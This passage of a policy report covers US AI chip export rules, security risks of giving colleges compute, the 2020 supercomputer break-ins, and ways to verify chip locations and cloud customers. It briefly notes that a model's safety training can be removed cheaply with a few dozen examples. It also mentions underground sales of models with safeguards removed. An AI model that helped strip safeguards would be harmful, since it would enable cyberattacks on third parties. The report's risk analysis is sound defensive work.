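In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and introduced new restrictions. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The new rule also covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Johnson reports that the Commerce Secretary considered the five countries more likely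 than most to let chips leak elsewhere (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

For an H200, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Buyer | Licence |
|---|---|
| Kenyan company in Kenya | Not needed |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Needed |
| American company in Malaysia | Not needed, but the seller must report the sale |
| Chinese company in China | Needed, with case-by-case review if the chip comes from the United States |
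| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Needed, with a presumption of denial |

The last two rows show that a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for Beijing than for Kuala Lumpur, although American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a data centre in Malaysia. The January rule's easier path covers only users in China and Macau. American regulators treat Hong Kong as part of China, so ByteDance and Tencent could keep chips there and satisfy both governments.

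### Why countries want chips of their own

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a country can impose its rules on AI more easily if the chips are on its territory. For example, a Kenyan law requiring data centres to keep records of large training runs would have no effect if nobody trained large models in Kenya. The United States can regulate developers because many are American, and the European Union can threaten to exclude them from a large market. Most countries have neither advantage, so hosting computing power might be their best chance to influence AI.

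Hosting data centres gives a government only limited power, though. If its rules are too expensive to follow, a cloud company can often move the work to another country, and the models the host country's citizens use may run abroad anyway. A government has more influence over a data centre that is hard to replace or that belongs to a local company.

More practically, a hospital or ministry that relies on a foreign AI service can lose access because of a price rise, a sanctions decision or a dispute between governments. Local chips reduce that risk but don't remove it, because the country still needs replacement chips from abroad and often foreign models. Local computing can also help a country's researchers examine the AI systems that people there use, for the same reasons it helps researchers at small American colleges.

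### What India, Africa, Brazil and the Emirates are building

Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* describes several large projects. Its author, Ilman Shazhaev, runs an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi and has an interest in making this market look promising, but his descriptions of the projects are fairly specific.

In India, Yotta Data Services runs more than 16,000 H100s and planned to roughly double that number. It supplies over half of the computing power in the government's AI programme. In February 2026, Bhashini, the government's translation service for 11 Indian languages, moved to Yotta from foreign cloud companies. The service reportedly ran about 40% better afterwards, although new hardware and software, as well as the change of location, may explain the gain.

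Cassava Technologies is installing 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. At the price per GPU that Texas A&M was paying, they would cost about $700 million. Nvidia reportedly estimated that all of Africa had only about 80 Nvidia GPUs before this. That estimate seems far too low unless it counts only the newest chips, since a cloud company was already offering V100s in South Africa in 2023. The 12,000 GPUs would be a huge increase for African users, but less than 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

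The largest projects are still mostly plans. Brazil's government has reserved 500 megawatts for an AI data centre in the state of Piauí, enough to run about 345,000 H100s. The United Arab Emirates is planning a 5-gigawatt campus with the United States, part of which should open by the end of the decade. The full campus could run about 3.4 million H100s, nearly 70 times the Diffusion Rule's basic national cap. The Emirates want to rent computing power to countries that can't build their own, but those countries would depend on the Emirates and on the American licences that the Emirates need.

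### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The controls have almost certainly limited China's supply of the best chips. The V100s that dominated China's cloud regions in the 2023 census needed no licence, and Chinese companies had bought some of their A100s before the restrictions began. The census may have missed chips that evaded the controls, since a cloud company that openly rented them out would risk losing its legal supply from Nvidia.

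It is harder to tell how much a shortage of chips slows AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Algorithms become 3 to 60 times more efficient each year, so a developer with a seventh of the compute could match a rival's model after about six to 21 months. These figures assume that both sides use the same share of their chips on one model and are otherwise identical, which is never quite true. They suggest that the controls can delay Chinese developers but not prevent them from gaining a given ability. DeepSeek's success with R1 and with distillation supports the same conclusion.

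A delay may still be useful if other governments and companies use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that a new model could exploit. But nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The relaxation in 2026 was a poor test of their effect because so few chips reached China.

### Whether the controls push buyers to other suppliers

James reports that Chinese manufacturers had already taken over much of their domestic market by the time the first H200s arrived. The American controls gave those manufacturers a protected market and a reason to expand, as critics had warned. But Beijing also wants an independent chip industry, and it restricted imports itself when the United States began to allow them. Chinese companies might have bought many more H200s if their government had let them.

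The amount of smuggling suggests that domestic chips were not yet a full replacement for Nvidia's, since few people would take the legal risk of importing Nvidia chips if they could buy something just as good at home.

There is much less sign of buyers elsewhere switching to Chinese chips. Yotta and Cassava use Nvidia chips, and the Emirati company Core42 uses chips from the American companies Nvidia and Qualcomm. The US government has also discouraged use of the main alternative, with BIS warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips on the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* had predicted that the rule would weaken America's position in AI, but the rule was dropped before the prediction could be tested.

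The new licence requirement in five countries is a better test. If Malaysian or Brazilian companies start buying from Huawei while similar companies in Kenya or India don't, the requirement will probably be part of the reason. The requirement took effect only on 19 November 2026, so any such change will take time to appear.

### Whether the controls harm other countries

So far, money, electricity and demand have probably held back the poorest countries more than export licences have. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the controls can't explain why so many countries outside China had only old chips in 2023. They suggest that new chips reach the American market first, and that cloud companies keep expanding where they already have the most customers. Even the Diffusion Rule's caps would not have affected Cassava's current plan, because its 12,000 chips average 2,400 per country, less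 than 5% of the basic cap.

Caps on chip exports are more restrictive for countries that can afford large projects. India's subsidised scheme had about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, so a cap of 50,000 might soon have limited it, depending on how many of those chips counted towards the cap and whether companies such as Yotta obtained American approval. Brazil's planned data centre could hold several times that number.

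Frequent rule changes also make such projects riskier. A Brazilian company planning a data centre faced a national cap in January 2025, no cap from that May, and a licence requirement from November 2026. It has to order chips and sign electricity contracts years ahead without knowing whether the rules will change again. An American competitor building nearby needs no licence for the same chips, which gives lenders a reason to prefer the American company.

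BIS could reduce this harm without giving up its checks on diversion. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would let Brazilian and Malaysian universities buy a research cluster without a licence. Under a limit of 200 chips per buyer each year, those 200 chips could hold a trillion-parameter model many times over, but would take about four years to reach the EU's training threshold. For larger orders, a deadline for decisions and a presumption of approval for companies that pass a security inspection would let local firms compete with American ones.

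## Security risks when more people and institutions get access

A university with a few hundred chips is unlikely to build a leading model in secret. But somebody could still misuse the chips, and every new account or site needs protection. Wider access brings five main risks:

| Risk | Who would be harmed | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user does something dangerous | People outside the research system, such as victims of a cyberattack | Large allocations with little review |
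| An outsider breaks in | Everyone who uses the machine | More accounts and slow software updates |
| A user passes an account or computing time to someone else | Researchers waiting for time, and the public if the recipient is dangerous | Free computing time that is worth a lot to others |
| Somebody steals a model or sensitive data | Patients, companies and others whose data is on the machine | Keeping such data on a machine with many users |
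| A regulator has more sites to watch | The public, if the regulator misses something | Many separately run clusters |

### Approved users who misuse their time

Some researchers have misused public machines to make money. In 2014, NSF's Inspector General reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. Taxpayers had paid for that time, and other researchers could have used it.

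No similar case has come to light of a researcher using AI on a public allocation to develop a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. This is only mildly reassuring, because supercomputing centres don't usually read their users' files and might not notice. AI companies are better placed to notice, since customers' requests pass through their systems. Plenty of misuse happens through ordinary commercial accounts. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts that it had linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned others too, but chose these because it had enough detail about them.

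### The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputing centres

In May 2020, intruders used stolen login details to break into research computers across Europe. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) counted nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the UK. WeLiveSecurity (2020) repeated a report that nine might have been affected in Germany alone, and Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* also listed a cluster in Barcelona. The Swiss national centre cut off outside access. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, offline and had to replace every password and login key, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

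The University of Bath had a much smaller machine, which cost £1.2 million and had 400 users, half of them students. James Davenport, who led Bath's response to the attack, describes it in detail in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). Bath had no plan for a security incident on this machine, and its manager was on paternity leave when a warning about ARCHER arrived late on a Monday evening. On Tuesday the team found that the intruders had access to an account that could also log in to Bath's machine. On Wednesday they learned that the email system had been treating their messages about the incident as spam. That afternoon they concluded that the machine was compromised and took it offline.

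The machine stayed offline for nine days, and researchers lost about 650,000 hours of processor-core time. Everyone who had used it during the attack also had to change their main university password, just before Bath's first online exams. The team found signs that the intruders had been preparing something, but could not tell whether they had taken anything. The team never found out how the intruders had gained control, so it had to put the machine back into service without knowing whether it had fixed the weakness. Six years later, Davenport wrote that the cause was still not publicly known.

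The motive is also disputed. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a network of research computing centres, investigated two of the incidents and concluded that the intruders wanted to use the processors to mine cryptocurrency. Davenport and others suspect that the mining hid another purpose. Both explanations could be right if the motive differed between centres.

Even though they found nothing abnormal on their machines, Flanders' supercomputing centres cancelled every login key that users had uploaded before 20 May 2020, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).

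There appears to be no public count of such break-ins, so their frequency is hard to judge. *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) reports that supercomputing centres often work in isolation and treat some security information as too sensitive to publish. The 2020 break-ins are still the best-known example, which suggests that large coordinated attacks on research computers are rare, though smaller ones may go unreported. Attacks on education in general are common, and ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* mentions incidents at a university and a secondary school in a single month of 2026.

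The risk is probably growing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI agents can search an organisation's systems for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than a human attacker, and they cost little to run. Colleges that attackers used to ignore may therefore become worth attacking.

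### Accounts and computing time passed to others

A researcher might lend an account to a friend, sell computing time, or apply on behalf of someone who isn't eligible. Depending on who gets access, this can range from a minor breach of the rules to a way around export controls.

There is good evidence that people resell access to commercial AI services. The NCSC lists illegal resellers among attackers' sources of AI, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell AI hacking services and models with their safeguards removed. There seems to be no comparable trade in public computing allocations. They would be awkward to resell, because an allocation ends on a fixed date and the centre can cancel it. ACCESS also prevents users from moving credits between projects, so nobody can collect unused credits from many projects and sell them in bulk.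 Colleagues probably lend each other access much more often, but hardly anyone would report it.

### Theft of models and data

Thieves would be more likely to target unpublished models, companies' confidential data and medical records than open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 three more British hospital trusts confirmed that thieves had taken patients' data in a 2024 attack on health-service systems. The same could happen at a college that kept medical records on a poorly protected research cluster. Bath reduced this risk by banning sensitive data from its machine.

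Models can also leak through people who have permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted it online for anyone to download. An evaluator who put a company's unreleased model on a shared public machine would risk a similar leak.

Copying a trillion-parameter model over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours. An office network might flag such a large transfer, but astronomers and climate scientists routinely move that much data, so the theft of a model might not stand out on a supercomputer.

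### More sites for a regulator to watch

If each of the 2,082 institutions that ACCESS has served had a cluster of 16 H100s, a regulator would have more than 2,000 extra sites to know about. Together they would hold about 33,000 chips, 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. No site this small could complete a large training run, so a regulator concerned with such runs could ignore any one of them.

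The extra sites matter more if the concern is people running or modifying existing models, which takes few chips, but regulators already can't see most of that activity. As Gomes points out, free software lets people run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers, and by 2025 the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models. No regulator is known to have missed something dangerous because it happened on a small college's cluster. A much bigger gap in oversight is that no one independently checks the largest developers' figures.

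### What a 10,000 chip-hour allocation adds

Almost any computer can be misused. To judge the effect of wider access, it helps to compare what someone could do with an allocation with what they could do without one:

added risk = chance of misuse × (possible harm with the allocation − possible harm without it)

An allocation of compute adds almost no risk if the recipient could do the same harm with rented chips or an open-weight model, even if that harm is serious.

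Renting the equivalent of a 10,000-hour H100 allocation would cost $56,000 at the 2023 price of $5.60 an hour. Prices have changed since then and vary between providers, but at half or double that price, it would cost $28,000 or $112,000. A criminal group or a small company could afford that, although most students could not.

At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 hours provide about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a 700th of the EU's threshold. That is enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens, but the result would be much worse than models that anyone can download for free. The exception is a specialised system trained on unusual data. Gupta and Reddie's example, software that recognises parts of warships, depends far more on good images than on a large cluster, so 10,000 hours might be plenty, though a few gaming computers might also be enough.

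Removing a model's safeguards takes even less computing. It cost $200 with Llama 2 Chat, and this allocation is worth 280 times as much. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. European rules hardly cover such small changes, because only someone who modifies a model significantly takes on a developer's duties.

An attacker would probably get the most from the allocation by running a model. Sixteen H100s could run a trillion-parameter open-weight model for 26 days and, on the earlier assumptions, generate about 19 billion tokens. An AI agent can do damage with much less compute. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, after receiving very basic instructions (Johnson, 2026,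 *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

However, attackers already have cheap ways to do this that don't require a university post or a successful application for supercomputer time. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the recent rise partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell access to AI services without permission. Attackers combine these with software designed for testing an organisation's defences. Loui said that even older open-weight models work well enough for many attackers.

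The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that AI mainly made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. More computing power could therefore allow more attacks, so a free allocation would be of some use to an attacker. But a criminal who can steal access or buy it cheaply has little reason to submit a real name and a project description to a government programme.

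An ordinary allocation of this size therefore adds little risk from approved users. Refusing it would harm honest researchers much more than attackers. Few academics have a budget for renting chips, so most could not pay $56,000 instead.

Some allocations, however, could give people computing they could not easily get otherwise. A person under US sanctions, for example, might struggle to rent chips legally but could use an allocation that someone passed on. Very large awards also need more caution. The largest British award, 1.4 million hours, would cost $7.8 million to rent and could provide about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the same speed, a fifth of the EU's threshold. Few people could get that much computing any other way.

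The test also leaves out the other things an account gives access to besides chips. Someone logged in to a shared machine may be able to reach other researchers' data or another university's systems, which a rented server wouldn't allow. For most allocations, the security of the shared system is therefore a bigger concern than the number of computing hours each person gets.

### Checking people and projects

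ACCESS first requires applicants and everyone on their projects to belong to a known organisation and use an email address from it. If one person's address doesn't match, ACCESS won't process any further requests from the project until the leader fixes the problem. The requirement keeps out people who invent an affiliation, but it would not have stopped the 2020 intruders, who used real researchers' accounts.

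Under ACCESS's research-security rules, users must not be associated with a country that the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism, or with anyone on four other government lists. These include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and lists of Chinese military companies and of foreign institutions that the Defense Department considers a risk to research. Foreign collaborators who pass these checks can join a project, but the American leader must have a substantial role and can't simply act as a front for them. Some computing centres have stricter rules.

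These lists are easy to apply but crude, because they bar harmless students at listed universities from getting accounts but don't stop dangerous people at unlisted ones. The project leader is responsible for checking every collaborator, which is difficult for a lecturer at a small college with no research-security office.

Reviewers then assess the project, examining larger requests more closely. They check whether its methods suit its aims, its plan is sound, it will use the machine efficiently and it fits any grant that supports it. The criteria do not cover whether the work could be dangerous. The computing centre's staff may notice an alarming project, but for the smallest awards they see only a short summary.

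Applications could include a few questions about danger, such as what the model will be able to do and whether the applicant plans to release it. For most projects, such as weather forecasting, these would take a minute to answer. Gupta and Reddie's definition of AI weaponisation could help, because it covers both a person's intention to cause harm and a system's ability to do so. For example, a scientist who studies poisons for medical reasons doesn't intend harm but could still build a model that designs new poisons. Reviewers could let the research go ahead but ask the scientist not to publish the model.

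ACCESS also publishes the project leader's name and institution and the project's title and summary. Its progress reports are a second check. A careful liar could get past both checks, but they make it harder to use a large amount of computing time anonymously.

### Separating users and watching the machine

Once a project receives its computing hours, the design of the machine limits what each user can reach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published security guidance for supercomputers on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), adapts 60 standard security measures to these machines. An earlier draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), describes how the parts fit together.

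The draft divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users enter through an access zone, where they should need a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. When they submit a job, a scheduling program assigns it to processors in the computing zone, and users can reach only those processors. Their files are in a storage zone, which they can use through the file system but can't log in to directly. Only administrators can enter the management zone, which controls the whole machine, and they should use a separate route. Access to one zone doesn't automatically give access to another.

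Researchers often write their own programs, so a computing centre can't restrict them to a short list of approved software, as an office might. The draft recommends isolating each user's software and running it without administrator rights to limit the damage a faulty or malicious program can do.

Requiring a second proof of identity might have stopped many of the intruders' logins in 2020, since stolen login details alone would not have been enough. It would not have fixed the unknown weakness that let the intruders take control of Bath's machine once they were inside.

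The centre should also record what happens on the machine. A job running on hundreds of processors can produce hundreds of records of the same event, and collecting too many records slows the machine down. The draft therefore gives priority to records from the management zone, then the access zone, with the storage and computing zones below them. This makes sense for catching intruders, who usually have to log in and try to gain more control, but the part of the machine where users' programs run gets the least detailed records. A centre that followed this advice would have a good chance of noticing a stolen account, but much less chance of noticing an approved user running a harmful model.

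Centres could look more closely at large AI jobs without reading everyone's files. They already know how many chips each job uses and for how long, so they could ask for an explanation when a job looks very different from the approved plan. For example, a crop-disease project that suddenly used hundreds of GPUs for a month would warrant an explanation. This check would miss most small jobs, but those add the least risk.

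Computing centres should close accounts that people no longer need. A forgotten account is useful to an intruder because nobody is likely to notice unusual activity on it. ACCESS doesn't usually extend allocations for courses, so that the centres can close students' unused accounts.

### What security costs a small college

NIST's guidance is voluntary for organisations outside government, and a college can adapt it to its needs, but following all of it would be a lot of work. The 60 adapted measures build on a standard set of 287, which range from staff training to fire protection. A university with a security office will already have many of these in place, but a college with one or two computing staff may not.

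Most of the cost of security is staff. A specialist hired for $150,000 a year to protect a 16-GPU cluster adds $1.07 to the cost of each GPU hour if the GPUs run constantly, and $3.45 if they are busy 31% of the time, the average on the National Research Platform. The same salary would add about two cents per GPU hour at Texas A&M if its 760 GPUs ran constantly.

Round-the-clock security monitoring takes about five specialists, or $750,000 a year, which no small college would spend on a teaching cluster. Most would do better to accept a slower response and turn the machine off if something looks wrong. Lessons can wait until Monday, so a college loses much less than a hospital would by shutting down its computers for a weekend.

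Software updates are a harder problem. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC advised organisations to install security updates within hours. Bath had been updating its supercomputer about once a year. Jobs there could run for up to a week, so before each update staff had to stop accepting new jobs and wait for existing ones to finish. Its newer machine has two sets of login computers, which should let staff update one while researchers use the other. The second set adds to the price, and a college with a single server has to interrupt its users. For most colleges, a short weekly interruption is still better than leaving a known weakness open for months.

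Even many large centres could not afford a complete backup machine. The draft suggests protecting the most important data and settings, and arranging to use a similar institution's machine in an emergency. Such an arrangement would take a college little more than the time to write an agreement.

NSF's regional hubs could pay for some of the staff, since their grants cover cybersecurity specialists. If twenty colleges shared one specialist, each would need $7,500 of the grant a year. A small college can also reduce the security work by keeping sensitive data off its cluster, blocking connections from the internet, and separating the cluster from the computers that handle payroll and exams. A classroom machine with these restrictions needs much less protection than a shared research system.

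### One shared system or many local ones

A large shared centre can afford better security than a small college, but a break-in there affects more people. Suppose twenty colleges each have their own machine, with a 5% chance of a serious break-in every year. On average, one college will have a break-in each year, and if the risks are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one in any given year. If the twenty share one machine with the same 5% risk, break-ins will be much rarer, but each one will stop work at all twenty, so the average number of colleges affected per year is still one. If better security reduces the risk to 2%, the average falls to 0.4.

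The percentages are invented, but the example shows that sharing a machine improves security only if the colleges spend some of the savings on protecting it. A large machine may also attract more capable intruders, because it holds more data and computing power in one place.

Separate machines can still share security risks. The 2020 intruders moved between centres because researchers had accounts at several of them. If the users of twenty local clusters log in to one another's machines, all twenty clusters could fail in the same week, leaving twenty small teams to investigate.

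Those teams would also need to warn one another. In 2020 ARCHER's operators learned of the attacks through the British and German branches of Cray, which had supplied the machine, rather than through an official channel. Bath heard through a group for regional supercomputing centres, and Davenport thinks universities outside that group were much worse off. Small colleges that run their own machines need to belong to a network that warns them when another member finds an intruder.

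For large models and sensitive data, a well-staffed shared centre is usually the safer choice, ideally with a second centre that can take over urgent work. Even there, medical records should be kept in a separate secure system. Small local machines are reasonable for teaching if a break-in would expose little more than coursework.

NSF encourages its hubs to join systems like the National Research Platform partly for help with administration. Letting the platform's staff manage a campus machine remotely would probably get updates to a small college much sooner, but anyone who broke into the platform's management system might be able to reach machines on dozens of campuses. The platform should therefore protect its administrators' accounts more strictly than any college protects its own, and each campus should be able to disconnect its machine without asking permission.

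## Checking where chips are and who is using them

Once a chip has gone abroad, the US government often doesn't know where it is or who is using it. The owner may resell the chip to someone who could not get a licence, or keep it and rent it to that person over the internet. Enforcing export controls therefore requires checking both where chips are and who uses them.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

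*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $13.5 billion.

Researchers start such estimates by counting the chips in known smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum. Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten of these schemes. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. The total depends heavily on that estimate. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 if investigators had uncovered half of all smuggling, but a million if they had uncovered a tenth.

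Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is in H100-equivalents rather than chips. The two figures would match if the average smuggled chip were about one and a half times as powerful as an H100. This is plausible because some of Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as powerful.

The AI chip supply chain makes smuggling easier. Most of the factories are outside the United States, so American investigators have few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

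BIS, which licenses chip exports, looks for signs of smuggling in trade and licensing records, intelligence reports, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. It also visits some buyers abroad. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments. Trackers can help build a case, but investigators use them only on shipments they already suspect.

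### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel to the chip and back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 kilometres.

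If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network equipment also adds delay. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 15 milliseconds to reply on a busy network. Operators can narrow down the location by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, or by testing from several servers, since the chip must be within the distance that each reply time allows. Near a border, the server has to be close to the chip for the test to show which side the chip is on.

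GPS is far more precise than signal delay, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to falsify. Signal delay is harder to falsify, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which machines regularly check that the other machines sold with them are still nearby. This shows that the machines are together, but not where they are.

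Measuring signal delay can help locate a chip only if the chip is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that this method reveals little about a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse.

### Signal delay compared with inspections and attestations

*Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, September 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways to check a chip's location: inspections in person, by mail and by video; inventory software; and geolocation by GPS, network connections or signal delay. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal delay and in-person inspections met all four criteria.

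The US Congress is also considering a simpler option, company attestations, in which a company declares where its chips are. The main choices compare as follows:

| Check | What it shows | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Easy to repeat for large numbers of chips | Covers only chips that are installed and connected |
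| Inspection in person | Particular chips are in a particular building | Strong evidence, and works for offline sites | Expensive to repeat |
| Video inspection | What the building looks like on camera | Cheaper than a visit | Weaker evidence than a visit |
| Company attestation | Where the company claims its chips are | Very cheap | No independent evidence |

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip, by picking serial numbers from the sales records and asking to see those chips. If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 60 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But they still have to travel to each site, and the result only holds for the day of the visit.

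CSET compared the costs of the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The result depends on CSET's assumed costs and smuggling rates, but it held across a very wide range of them. CSET would therefore use signal delay to find suspicious cases and inspections to investigate them.

CSET called the cost of such a system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems low for a complete system, which also needs inspectors and someone to track resales. But even $50 million a year would be less than 1% of the yearly value of the smuggled chips at the price used above.

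CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. It also thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an imperfect check would still be a useful early warning. That is reasonable if officials treat a passed check as evidence, rather than proof, that a chip is where it should be.

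CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or an independent organisation. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, and BIS could later require whichever worked best.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

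Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre may be where its seller said it would be while a company in Shanghai uses it over the internet. The data centre's operator is best placed to know who the user is.

Cloud companies can check their customers much as banks do. Under proposals for such "know-your-customer" checks, they would record the identity, ultimate owners and key staff of any customer using large amounts of computing, along with the purpose of the work.

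*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, as well as how the chips are connected and how much power and network capacity they use. In one test, software used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

Software that detects AI training can be right about 95% of jobs and still raise mostly false alarms, because most jobs are not large training runs. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right about 95% of each kind. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alerts will be false. Staff could use the alerts to decide whom to question, but the alerts are too unreliable for cutting off customers automatically. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to hide what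 they are doing.

The survey also describes a simpler proposal, in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 needs about 6.9 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. A cloud company could ask a customer to explain its plans after 3.5 million chip-hours, about halfway to the threshold. If a customer used several cloud companies, regulators would have to combine their records to get the customer's total, as with training spread over several sites.

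Cloud companies have to report much less than they could. The US executive order of October 2023 required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main American duties now come from export rules and apply to particular sales. For example, H200 sales to China require a list of remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

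BIS has also offered faster access to chips in return for information. Under a 2024 scheme, it could approve a foreign data centre in advance after a review that might require details of its customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe. The scheme gives honest operators a reason to cooperate, but an operator that wants to hide its customers from American officials won't apply.

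### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often legally rent one in another country. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026).

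Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS decides applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, roughly the size of the Texas A&M system, or about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. The limit applies to each data centre combined with any linked data centres that work with it as a single system. A cluster of that size is too slow for frontier training, so the rule mostly doesn't affect small customers. The limit restricts inference much less, since 760 H100s could hold 47 copies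 of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. If an operator bought chips for a Thai bank and later wants to rent a large number of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence first. Operators that were already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

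The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS would struggle to carry out these checks itself because private companies abroad hold the customer records. BIS also warns that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or adding licence requirements.

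Recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it means a data centre has to know whether a customer's chips are running a recommender or a language model. The software described above was built to recognise AI training, not to tell those two apart, so operators will probably have to rely on what customers tell them, supported by contracts and occasional questions.

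Chip factories also need to check their customers. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The November rule makes it harder for factories to treat an unapproved designer's chips as exempt from the controls, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be among the main issues. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

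### The Chip Security Act

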